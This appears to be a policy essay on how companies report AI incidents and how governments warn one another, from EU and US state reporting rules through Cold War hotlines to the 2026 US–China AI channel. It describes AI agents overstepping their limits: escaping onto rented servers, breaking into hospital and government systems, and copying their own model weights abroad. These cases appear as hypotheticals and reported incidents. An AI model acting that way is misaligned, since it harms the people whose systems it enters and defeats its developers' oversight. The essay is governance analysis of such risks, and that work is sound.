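Under the EU rules, when B hears depends heavily on how the company classifies the incident. If it counts as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, B could hear on day 11. If the company treats it only as serious harm to health, B might not hear until day 24, as in California.

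If patients were at imminent risk, California's deadline for the company to report would move up to day five, and B could hear on day ten. But on day four the engineers may not know that surgeons have postponed operations. If nobody has been injured, the company may not have to report at all, and B may never hear officially.

New York's 72-hour deadline would bring the company's report forward to day seven and the call to B forward to day 12. The company would then account for three of the eight days between discovery and the call, and the government for five. At that point, shortening the company's deadline further would save less time than setting a deadline for officials.

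California's 15-day reporting deadline is hard to justify by the amount of paperwork. The state's form is required to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could fill it in within an hour. The form doesn't have to cover which countries are affected or which servers the agent is using, so an official who wanted to warn B might have to call the company first. Companies following the EU code report much more, including the affected parties, the chain of events and the cause, but they can add details later, in updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

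Companies don't have to wait for any of this. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act forbids a company from phoning B's CERT on day four.

### Why companies wait

Uncertainty is the most defensible reason for a company to delay a warning, and it is the reason OpenAI gave for its late notice of the Medicare intrusion, but the rules don't require companies to be certain before they report. California and New York let companies amend their reports, and China asks for a preliminary report if the cause is still unclear. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

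Liability is harder to deal with. A report creates a dated record of what the company knew, which injured patients might later use in court. Under the EU code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that this will hold in practice. New York's Act gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their rights under other laws intact. The Act also can't stop a hospital in country B from suing under B's law.

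The fines for not reporting an incident are small by comparison. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A lawsuit or the loss of one big customer could easily cost more. If managers think nobody else will discover the incident, the fine gives them little reason to report it.

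Companies also worry about trade secrets, since an account of how an agent escaped may describe an unreleased model or the company's security. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California also tells officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing on a report. This probably makes companies more willing to report, but it gives a cautious official a reason not to share the report with a foreign government.

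Competition also discourages reporting, because the first company to report honestly may look like the least safe. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer with ten reported incidents is careless or just better at finding them. A legal duty to report helps only if it makes the company's rivals report too, and regulators can't easily check whether they do when the evidence is in the companies' own logs.

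### Getting companies to report sooner

One proposed remedy is to protect companies that report. Gomez and colleagues cite international aviation rules, which require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. China offers more limited protection, with lighter penalties possible for operators that took reasonable precautions, followed their emergency plans, reduced the damage and reported on time. Complete immunity would go too far, because a reckless company could escape the consequences just by reporting. A better rule would stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but still let them use the logs and hold the company responsible for what its agent did.

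Removing the company's name from a warning could also help. California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymised incident summaries every year from January 2027, and New York follows a year later. These may reveal patterns, but they will come too late to warn anyone. A useful anonymous warning would go out the same day and include the server addresses and the method of the break-in. Country B's CERT could then block the agent without knowing who built it.

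Such anonymity might not last long. The EU code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so a well-informed reader could often guess the company's name. Anonymity would also be the wrong approach if B suspected a deliberate attack, because B would then want to know whose agent it was.

Direct emergency contacts would save officials time finding the right person. New York requires every large developer to name three people who can answer official inquiries. China has a hotline, 12387, for cybersecurity incidents. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies. They also proposed regular interviews with employees at AI companies and resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants. An inspector who learned of the hospital break-in on day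 four could tell the government that afternoon, without waiting for the company's lawyers to agree on a report.

A foreign government could also use these contacts to get questions to companies. Suppose B's CERT noticed on day two that the intruder worked faster than any human and asked A's government whether an AI agent might be responsible. With a list of contacts, an official in A could ask every large developer the same question in an afternoon and prompt them to check their logs. New York's list would make this possible, although the Act does not require any of the three people to take calls at night.

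## Hotlines and diplomatic back-channels

Officials who decide to warn another country must choose whom to contact and how. In the hospital case, A's president could write to B's president, a duty officer could email another duty officer, or a trusted adviser could speak privately to B's ambassador. The choice affects how fast the warning arrives and how useful it is, because people at different levels can promise different things.

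### What each channel can commit a government to

| Channel | Who communicates | What they can commit their government to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Presidents or prime ministers | Anything the leader has the power to order or promise | Moscow–Washington link, 1963 |
| Staffed notification centre | Duty officers, day and night | Nothing new; they pass on notices and questions that their governments have already agreed to exchange | US and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 |
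| Military line | Defence ministers or commanders | What their own forces will do | US–China Defense Telephone Link |
| Confidential back-channel | Emissaries whom the leaders trust | A private deal, if the leaders stand behind it | Kissinger and Dobrynin in the early 1970s |
| Unofficial expert talks | Scientists and former officials | Nothing, though they can advise people in government | Scientists' dialogues on AI |

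A hotline agreement doesn't oblige anyone to use the hotline. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) commits the American and Soviet governments only to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to their leaders. By contrast, *Protocol I to the Agreement* that set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers requires both countries to send notices of ballistic missile launches through the centres. An officer there can send a notice without waiting for a political decision.

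Back-channels let leaders make concessions that they would never make in public. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, secretly negotiated a statement of principles before the Moscow summit of 1972. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) reports that Nixon then asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to help him pretend that they had agreed on it at the summit, to protect his relationship with his secretary of state. The drawback is that the officials who have to carry out a secret deal may not know it exists, which would be serious if a country's regulators had to seize servers the same night.

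Military hotlines mostly serve to keep small incidents from escalating. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) distinguishes them from leaders' hotlines on the ground that officers can use them to deal with a collision or a stray aircraft between themselves before it becomes a crisis for politicians.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. Khrushchev eventually broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow because sending it through diplomats would have taken longer. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and it began operating on 30 August 1963.

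The hotline between Washington and Moscow began with teleprinters that exchanged written messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. It was never the red telephone of popular imagination. Each side wrote in its own language. The two governments later added a satellite link and fax machines, and since 2008 the hotline has carried email.

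In June 1967, while Israel was fighting Egypt, Jordan and Syria, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days, by Simon and Simon's count. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson sent help. Moscow could easily have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the Americans were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the assurance on to Egypt.

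Two days later Kosygin used the same link to make a threat. Israel was still fighting despite Johnson's assurances, and Kosygin warned of "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The fighting soon stopped. Miller points out that this was at least partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights.

In the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages, but only eight went over the hotline because ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster. Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October, when Israel did not comply with a ceasefire, and again three days later, after Washington had put its forces on higher alert. The ceasefire took hold mainly because of American pressure on Israel.

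The case most like an AI malfunction came in 1984, when Moscow contacted Washington about a cruise missile it had launched by mistake, which crashed in Finland. According to an article in The Conversation, the hotline helped prevent a confrontation.

Leaders have also used the hotline in ways its founders did not intend. Kissinger wrote that he sent a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter used it in March 1977 to push arms control talks along. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he used it to send what he described as his toughest message as president. Simon and Simon (2024) conclude that repeated breaches of the hotline's unwritten rules in the Carter years weakened those rules.

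### The risk reduction centres and the cyber warning of 2016

On 15 September 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in April 1988. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes them as an "always open" channel for messages about arms control. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. According to a 1988 White House statement, they can exchange voluntary "good will" notifications as well as compulsory ones.

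The American centre used to receive more than 1,000 Russian messages a year, according to Time. Most stopped in 2023, when Russia suspended New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Occasional launch notices still arrived, and staff on both sides kept up daily contact. New START expired in February 2026, but Russian officials have said they remain committed to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

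In June 2013 the United States and Russia added three links for cyber incidents, described in the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* (2013). Their CERTs would exchange technical data, their risk reduction centres would handle formal questions about serious incidents, and a secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

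The United States first used the centres' cyber channel on 31 October 2016, to warn Russia against hacking the presidential election. NBC News quoted part of the message: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The US Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, and found that only three had any substance. The United States sent technical details of the hacking. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

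Both sides sent and received messages through the channel, but it is doubtful that the channel achieved anything. President Obama had already confronted President Putin in person that September. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that the administration considered its warning delivered at that point. It used the cyber channel mainly to answer Russia's frequent complaint that Washington bypassed official routes. Rice thought the warnings as a whole had some effect, because Russia seemed able to do more and decided not to, but she couldn't be certain.

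*Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), an article on a specialist blog, argues that the link was an odd choice. The two governments had designed it for sharing technical information about intrusions that might look like deliberate attacks, but the White House used it to make a political threat. The article suggests that the leaders' hotline probably seemed too dramatic.

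### Silence between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also have a leaders' hotline and a military line, and Miller lists a cyber hotline from 2016. Having these lines has not guaranteed that the two countries talk. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, reports that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001. China left the military line unused during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

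Beijing did not formally suspend the military line in either case. It didn't need to, because a call requires 48 hours' notice and the other side's agreement. The two countries also don't routinely warn each other the way Washington and Moscow do. The Congressional Research Service notes that China reportedly gave the United States little notice before launching a missile from a submarine on 6 July 2026. This history raises doubts about the AI incident line that American officials announced in September 2026, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy reported in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

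### The argument for an AI hotline

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building back-channels for AI crises on the model of the Cold War "red phones". The argument that such a link would prevent a dangerous overreaction rests on five premises:

1. A government may mistake an AI incident for an attack.
2. The government that sends the message knows what happened.
3. The message arrives before the other government decides how to respond.
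4. The other government answers.
5. It believes the message.

The full argument works only if all five hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, but a hotline can fail often in this way even if no part of it is especially weak.

Hostile governments are in real danger of mistaking an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one, as the American working paper that led to the 1963 hotline already warned. AI agents make this mistake easier. A missile has a launch site, but an agent that breaks into a hospital from rented servers in a third country may leave much the same traces as a human hacker. The danger is much smaller between friendly governments. Nobody in Canberra seems to have thought that the United States was attacking Australia when an OpenAI agent got into the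 Medicare portal. Australia needed earlier notice, which an email could have given, and a hotline would have added little.

A government sending a hotline message may not know what happened, and this is a bigger problem for AI than it was for missiles. Armed forces that fire a missile by mistake usually find out at once. A government may take weeks to learn what a company's AI agent has done, and even then it mostly has to repeat what the company tells it. Johnson faced a similar problem in 1967, when he gave Kosygin assurances about Israel, whose forces he didn't control. Kosygin replied on 10 June that Johnson's information was "not borne out". Simon and Simon found that Israel's behaviour was a substantial reason why the leaders lost trust in each other in both wars.

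An official in country A who promises that the company has stopped its agent could lose B's trust in the same way. It would be safer to say what A has confirmed and what it doesn't know, and to give a time for the next message. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for reporting without an explanation. The two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of even an "unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation, according to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on nuclear disarmament.

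### Arriving before the decision

AI agents can do damage faster than diplomats can exchange messages. By the time an official in country A has found a translator, an agent may have locked every computer in country B's hospitals. A hotline cannot prevent damage that happens this quickly, and automatic circuit-breakers are better suited to the task.

But a hotline message only has to arrive before B's leaders decide whether to retaliate, and governments usually take much longer to make that decision. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary at the time, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that on 1 October 2016, after a summer of intrusions into American election systems, the Obama administration had still not decided to blame Russia publicly. An explanation a day or two after the intrusions would still have come before that decision. This extra time disappears if a military allows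 automated systems to retaliate without human approval.

Most of the avoidable delay comes from people and procedures. At the most dangerous point of the 1973 crisis, Brezhnev waited eight hours for Nixon's reply. The US–China military line requires 48 hours' notice, which would be far worse. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend adapting that line to military AI incidents. Dropping the notice period would be an obvious first step.

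Duty officers could save hours if they had authority to send a first warning without a minister's approval. They would still need approval for anything that sounded like a promise or an admission. Agreed templates would also save time in drafting and translation. For an AI incident, a template could have fields for what happened and when, which systems are affected, whether the developer can stop the agent, what remains unknown and what the sender wants the recipient to do.

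A government using a message template still has to decide what policy to communicate. VOA reported that the American message of October 2016 used a template designed for crises, but a senior intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it drew no clear line and named no consequences.

### Getting an answer

China's silences in 1999 and 2001, which were not caused by slow equipment, are the strongest evidence against relying on a hotline. A government that is angry, or that doesn't yet know what its own forces have done, may prefer to say nothing. Elmgren and Koh conclude that an AI channel should belong to civilian agencies, because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. They also want officials to use it regularly for minor matters.

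Regular test messages reveal broken equipment and wrong contact details, and they help the people at each end get to know each other. The American and Russian centres support the case for regular contact, since their daily exchanges outlasted most of the treaty business they were there to handle. But regular use does not guarantee that a line will stay open. Miller writes that North and South Korea use theirs every day for routine purposes, except when they interrupt it in periods of tension.

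Routine use protects a line from neglect much better than from a deliberate refusal to talk. It also suits a staffed centre better than a leaders' hotline, where a call gets attention partly because calls are so rare. In 1962 the United States proposed reserving the hotline for emergencies for this reason. A country could reasonably have both a busy line for duty officers and a quiet one for leaders.

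A warning to B can be useful even if B's government never replies, because B's CERT can still act on it. But the request to C to preserve the rented servers achieves nothing unless someone in C acts on it. If nobody does, A might have to ask another country to help. In June 1967, Johnson had no way of reaching the Syrian government, so he asked Kosygin to contact Damascus for him, and Kosygin did.

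### Being believed

By the late 1960s the hotline was no faster than ordinary diplomacy, yet leaders kept using it. Simon and Simon think they did so because choosing the hotline signals a wish to set suspicion aside for the moment and invites the other leader to do the same. In their account, the leaders don't have to trust each other in general, only act as if they did until the crisis is over.

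They expect this to work only if both leaders see the situation as a crisis, their messages stay private and pass only between them, and they lack the personal trust that would make the hotline unnecessary. Kosygin's messages in 1967 fit the theory well. In a letter on 27 May, he held Johnson responsible for any Israeli attack and threatened to help the victims. On 5 June, over the hotline, he dropped the threats and wrote of "the duty of all great powers" to end the fighting. Johnson replied in almost the same words.

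The evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Simon and Simon studied two crises, chose both partly because they ended well, and had few Soviet documents. War had also broken out between the two letters, which might have made Kosygin more cooperative regardless of the channel. Few other researchers have tested such ideas, and in their later study Simon and Simon describe the literature on hotlines as scant and mostly descriptive.

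Kosygin, too, relied on more than trust. When he told the Egyptian ambassador that American forces were not taking part in the war, he cited both Johnson's personal assurance and Soviet intelligence, which had seen nothing unusual. In 2016, two of the three conditions were missing, because Moscow denied that it had done anything to discuss and American officials leaked their own message to the press.

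Messages between duty officers on an AI incident channel would lack the symbolic weight of a message from a president, so B would have to rely mainly on what it could check. If A sends the exact times the agent opened certain files, and B's hospitals find the same times in their own logs, B knows that A has genuine records of the break-in. The matching times would not show that the agent acted against orders. To establish that, B would probably need to see the agent's instructions and the company's test records, which A's leaders might have to request from the company.

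### Forged voices and messages

A government that receives a message has to know who sent it before judging whether it is true. A familiar voice is no longer good evidence, because AI can imitate one convincingly. Governments already preferred writing for important messages, because exact wording matters and translators need time. Voice forgery gives them another reason to write, as long as the recipient can confirm who sent the text and that nobody has changed it.

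The 1963 hotline relied on secret keys. Each government prepared key tapes for the messages it would send, and the two sides handed them over through their embassies. The risk reduction centres at first kept their keys on floppy disks and used a one-time pad, a method that combines each piece of the message *m* with a random key *k* that the sender never uses again:

*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*

Here *c* is the encrypted text and ⊕ is an operation that a computer can undo only with the same key. Without *k*, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except perhaps its length. But this encryption doesn't authenticate the message. An intruder who intercepts *c* and correctly guesses where the word HOLD appears can alter those four characters so that the recipient decrypts them as FIRE. The intruder can do this without the key, using only the difference between the two words.

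Modern systems prevent this with a message authentication code. The sender's computer calculates a short code from the whole text and a secret key, and the recipient's computer repeats the calculation. If an intruder has changed a single letter, the codes will almost certainly differ and the recipient rejects the message. The message also includes a serial number and the time, so the recipient can detect a genuine warning that an intruder has recorded and sent again a month later.

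The code proves only that someone with the key sent those exact words. The duty officer may have sent them after a forged call from a minister, or an intruder may control the terminal. The second possibility is much more likely if an AI agent has broken into government networks, so the terminal should be on a separate network. For the most serious messages, two officials could approve the text and the recipient could confirm it over a different line. A separate line would also help if the incident disabled ordinary telecommunications. Miller cites a warning from 1991 that the Moscow–Washington hotline could not survive a nuclear exchange, and an AI hotline that failed in a network outage would have a similar defect.

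### Lies and delays

An authenticated message can still be a lie. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev falsely promised Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba. He made the promise through ordinary diplomatic channels, but he could have made it just as easily over a hotline. Miller accepts that a dishonest government could use a hotline to deceive, coerce or prepare a surprise.

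An escaped AI agent would be a particularly convenient excuse for a cyberattack. A government could order the attack, report that a company's agent had escaped, and ask the victim to wait while engineers investigated. If the victim agreed, the attackers would gain time to copy more data. Simon and Simon, who are generally optimistic about hotlines, also warn that misplaced trust invites exploitation.

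Refusing the call would not stop the attack, though, and B would lose the chance to hear an explanation that might be true. B would do better to listen while its CERT keeps working to close the hole in the hospital systems, and to ask for things a liar would be reluctant to give, such as the server addresses or a commitment to cut the agent off by a fixed time. If the attack continues after that time, either A was lying or it doesn't control the agent. Either way, B should stop relying on A's assurances. The "escaped agent" explanation would also be much less believable if the same country gave it again within a year.

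Answering too quickly can also be dangerous. Miller notes that a hotline can outpace reports from diplomats and intelligence agencies, and that speed and clarity can hurt when a little ambiguity would let both sides back down. A duty officer in B could confirm within minutes that the message had arrived, and send a substantive reply after someone had looked at the logs.

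## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government's official summary of the agreement has one sentence about the channel. Neither government has published anything like the protocol that governs missile notices between Washington and Moscow, so it's hard to tell whether the channel will become operational.

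### From Geneva to the trade talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

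The 2026 agreement grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

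Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva, so this was presumably the first only within those consultations.

There is a case for using trade negotiators, since they meet often and both presidents pay attention to what they agree. But if the channel stays with them, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. At their Washington summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Elmgren and Koh argue that civilian contacts may survive a dispute better than military ones, but trade contacts between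 these two countries may not last much longer than military ones would.

### Two versions of the agreement

The White House published its fact sheet on the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its list of results the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

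| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
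| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions match in substance but use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for systems far more capable than any human. In an emergency, an officer in Beijing who received a message about an "SI incident" could easily think that an American laboratory had lost control of such a system, when the sender meant a faulty chatbot. An official might also decide that an incident involving an ordinary AI agent doesn't count because the agent isn't advanced enough. A short shared glossary would prevent both mistakes.

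A bigger change came between Bessent's remarks of 20 September and the texts published at the end of that week, when the "notification mechanism" became a "communication channel" and the reference to national security disappeared. A notification mechanism implies that each government will tell the other about certain events, whereas a communication channel, like the Moscow–Washington hotline, can exist for years without obliging anyone to use it. The negotiators may have made firmer commitments in an unpublished document. If not, Washington got a way to communicate with Beijing but not the promise of warnings it had asked for.

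### What is still not public

Bessent announced in a speech on 10 November that the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This is the closest either government has come to publishing a rule for the channel.

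| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", with no definition; Bessent speaks of serious ones |
| Who decides to send an alert? | Nothing |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing |
| How fast is a reply due? | Nothing; Bessent's "prompt" refers to the warning |
| What follows an alert? | Nothing |
| Does the channel cover military systems? | Nothing; China lists a separate military agreement on crisis communication |

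Bessent's phrase about a country's own models covers the simple case, in which an American company's system malfunctions and Washington tells Beijing. It does not fit a case in which a criminal gang in a third country runs a model that a Chinese company has released for anyone to download. Beijing could reasonably answer that the incident has nothing to do with China, even though the company's engineers may know best how to stop the model.

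It also leaves out a government that has been attacked and doesn't know whose model is responsible. That government needs to ask the other side, which may not know it has anything to report until it is asked. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a channel used only for admitting responsibility would have been no use until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

According to the Chinese list, the armed forces of both countries are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This agreement appears below the eight numbered results, with no stated connection to AI.

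The talks did not cover export controls on AI chips, and neither government mentions them in its text on the dialogue. This probably made agreement easier, since China had used the Geneva meeting to object to American restrictions. It also means the channel has to work while the dispute continues. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

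### The Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump used the occasion to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

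Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention the incident channel or the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that both governments had promised for November. The Korea Times had interpreted the promise as referring to the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the exchange may have been only a few sentences between the two presidents, who also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss.

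The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on a principle for military AI. He gave two versions of it in the interview: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover every decision, even a program's choice of route for a supply truck. The second would cover only major operations, and a single drone strike might not count as one. Neither version defines what it means for a human to be involved, so an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a list of targets and a general who spends a week on the plan would both count.

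Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military AI, so the public evidence for the agreement is mainly Bessent's word. The agreement may still be real, since Xi's call for human control is compatible with it and leaders often agree on things that their press offices leave out. But the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer, and a better basis for holding either government to its word.

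### Would anyone use it?

Bessent presents the channel as a way to replace secrecy with openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compare it to the Cold War red telephone, and describes its purpose as helping to defuse serious incidents. Such a channel is needed because companies in each country have AI agents that could cause damage in the other.

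George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told ABC News that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Until somebody publishes the rules for how it works, they can copy only the idea of having such a channel. It would also be a bad precedent if nobody turns out to be monitoring the channel.

Other supporters care more about regular contact than about the announcement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability depend less on Trump and Xi's personal relationship. Elmgren and Koh's proposal for routine use has a similar aim.

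Routine use conflicts with Bessent's wish to reserve warnings for serious incidents. A channel reserved for serious incidents may be silent for a year, and the official on duty when the first alert arrives will never have handled one. But officials who are alerted to every incident will learn to skim the alerts. Marking urgent and routine messages differently would address both problems. Officials could exchange a monthly note on minor incidents and a weekly test message, neither of which would require an urgent answer, and keep the urgent marking for events on a short agreed list.

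Sceptics can point out that Beijing left American calls unanswered on older hotlines in several crises, and that a new line would not change the reasons. The new channel may still do better than the older ones, because an AI accident at a private company is less humiliating for a government than a military collision. The government can blame the company.

A second sceptical argument is that the channel will take the place of firmer limits on AI. A government that opposes binding rules can point to the channel when asked what it is doing about safety, but a warning that an agent has escaped does not make the next agent safer. On this view, the Shenzhen meeting went badly, because Trump rejected global rules eight weeks after agreeing to the channel.

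The argument would be stronger with evidence that the two countries had been close to agreeing on limits and settled for a channel instead. The history of the US–Soviet hotline gives it little support. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline memorandum in June 1963 and a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. The Cuban missile crisis had made both sides want agreements, so the hotline may not have helped produce the treaty, but it evidently didn't prevent it. A log of incidents that both governments accept as accurate might even make limits easier to negotiate, since they can't currently be sure they are talking about the same problem.

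China has its own reason for caution, since Washington might end up defining the threats. Before the September summit, Bessent said he wanted a shared vision of "common threats". In November he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said an American lead was the best defence against them. If American officials apply that view to the channel, Beijing will mostly receive complaints about Chinese models. Washington used its cyber link with Moscow in much the same way in 2016.

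A neutral list of triggers would deal with much of this. Like Gomez and Machado's conditions for immediate escalation, it could describe events without regard to which country built the model. Such a list would not favour Washington, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal in 2026 were both American.

### An agent escapes onto Chinese servers

Suppose country A in the hospital case is the United States and country C is China. An American company's agent has escaped, is running on rented servers near Shanghai, and may have copied its own model weights there. The company finds out on day four.

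The channel can't help until the company has told Washington. Under California's rules that could take another 15 days, so an agreement that both governments will answer within the hour would save little time by itself. Each government would need an arrangement with its own companies to report a suspected escape to the channel's staff the same day. The staff also need authority to send a first message before anyone is certain what has happened to the weights.

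On the Chinese side, the message has to reach someone with power over the servers. A trade official in Beijing would have to find the right colleague in the police or the cyberspace administration, explain what an AI agent is doing in a data centre near Shanghai, and persuade that colleague to act on an American request. It would be much quicker for each government to name in advance an office that can order a hosting company to disconnect a server. A sensible rule might give that office one hour to confirm receipt and six to report what it has done. (These numbers are only illustrations. The two governments would have to test what their officials can manage.)

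The harder problem is that the request could give China the model. If the agent has copied its weights to the servers, Washington would be asking a rival to seize machines that hold one of the most advanced American models. China could copy the weights before switching the servers off, and Washington would be unable to tell. The United States is tightening chip controls to slow Chinese AI, so American officials might well prefer to spend a few days looking for another solution.

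This makes the channel least attractive for the escapes where it is most needed. If the agent still depends on the company's own computers, Washington can call safely because there are no weights in China to lose, but the company can also stop the agent without China's help. If a very capable model has copied itself to China, only the Chinese authorities can stop it quickly, but calling them could lead them to the weights.

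Good design can reduce this risk but probably not remove it. The first message could give only server addresses, times and the agent's behaviour, leaving out how the model works. The two governments could agree in advance that the hosting company will cut the network connection first and that nobody will open the disks until both sides have discussed them. The United States could not check that China was keeping to this, but a breach could come to light later, for instance if a Chinese company released a model that behaved suspiciously like the missing one. The Chinese authorities may also find the agent without being told. The United States would then have lost the weights and would have to explain why it said nothing.

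Even a perfect bilateral exchange between the United States and China would leave out country B, whose hospitals are under attack. The two governments could solve this with a simple agreement that either may pass the server addresses and the method of attack to the CERT of any affected country without asking the other first.

### A military acts on a false report

The second test is a case like the Chinese cargo ship that American forces nearly boarded in spring 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake. The principle Bessent described would not have helped, because it addresses machines that act on their own. Humans were involved throughout this case, since an analyst consulted the chatbot and officers planned the interception. The principle does not cover people who believe a machine that is wrong, which is likely to happen fairly often.

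An AI incident channel would not have helped the officers planning the boarding either, because they thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling. An admiral would have needed a very good reason to ask Beijing about the cargo, because asking would have revealed that the Americans were watching the ship. If the report had been true, the crew could then have changed course or thrown the evidence overboard.

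A channel becomes more useful once military forces are moving. If a Chinese warship had noticed American aircraft approaching and prepared to defend the cargo ship, the most urgent message would have been that the Americans were turning back. That message would not have needed to mention AI, and an explanation of how a chatbot invented a nuclear shipment could have waited until the next morning.

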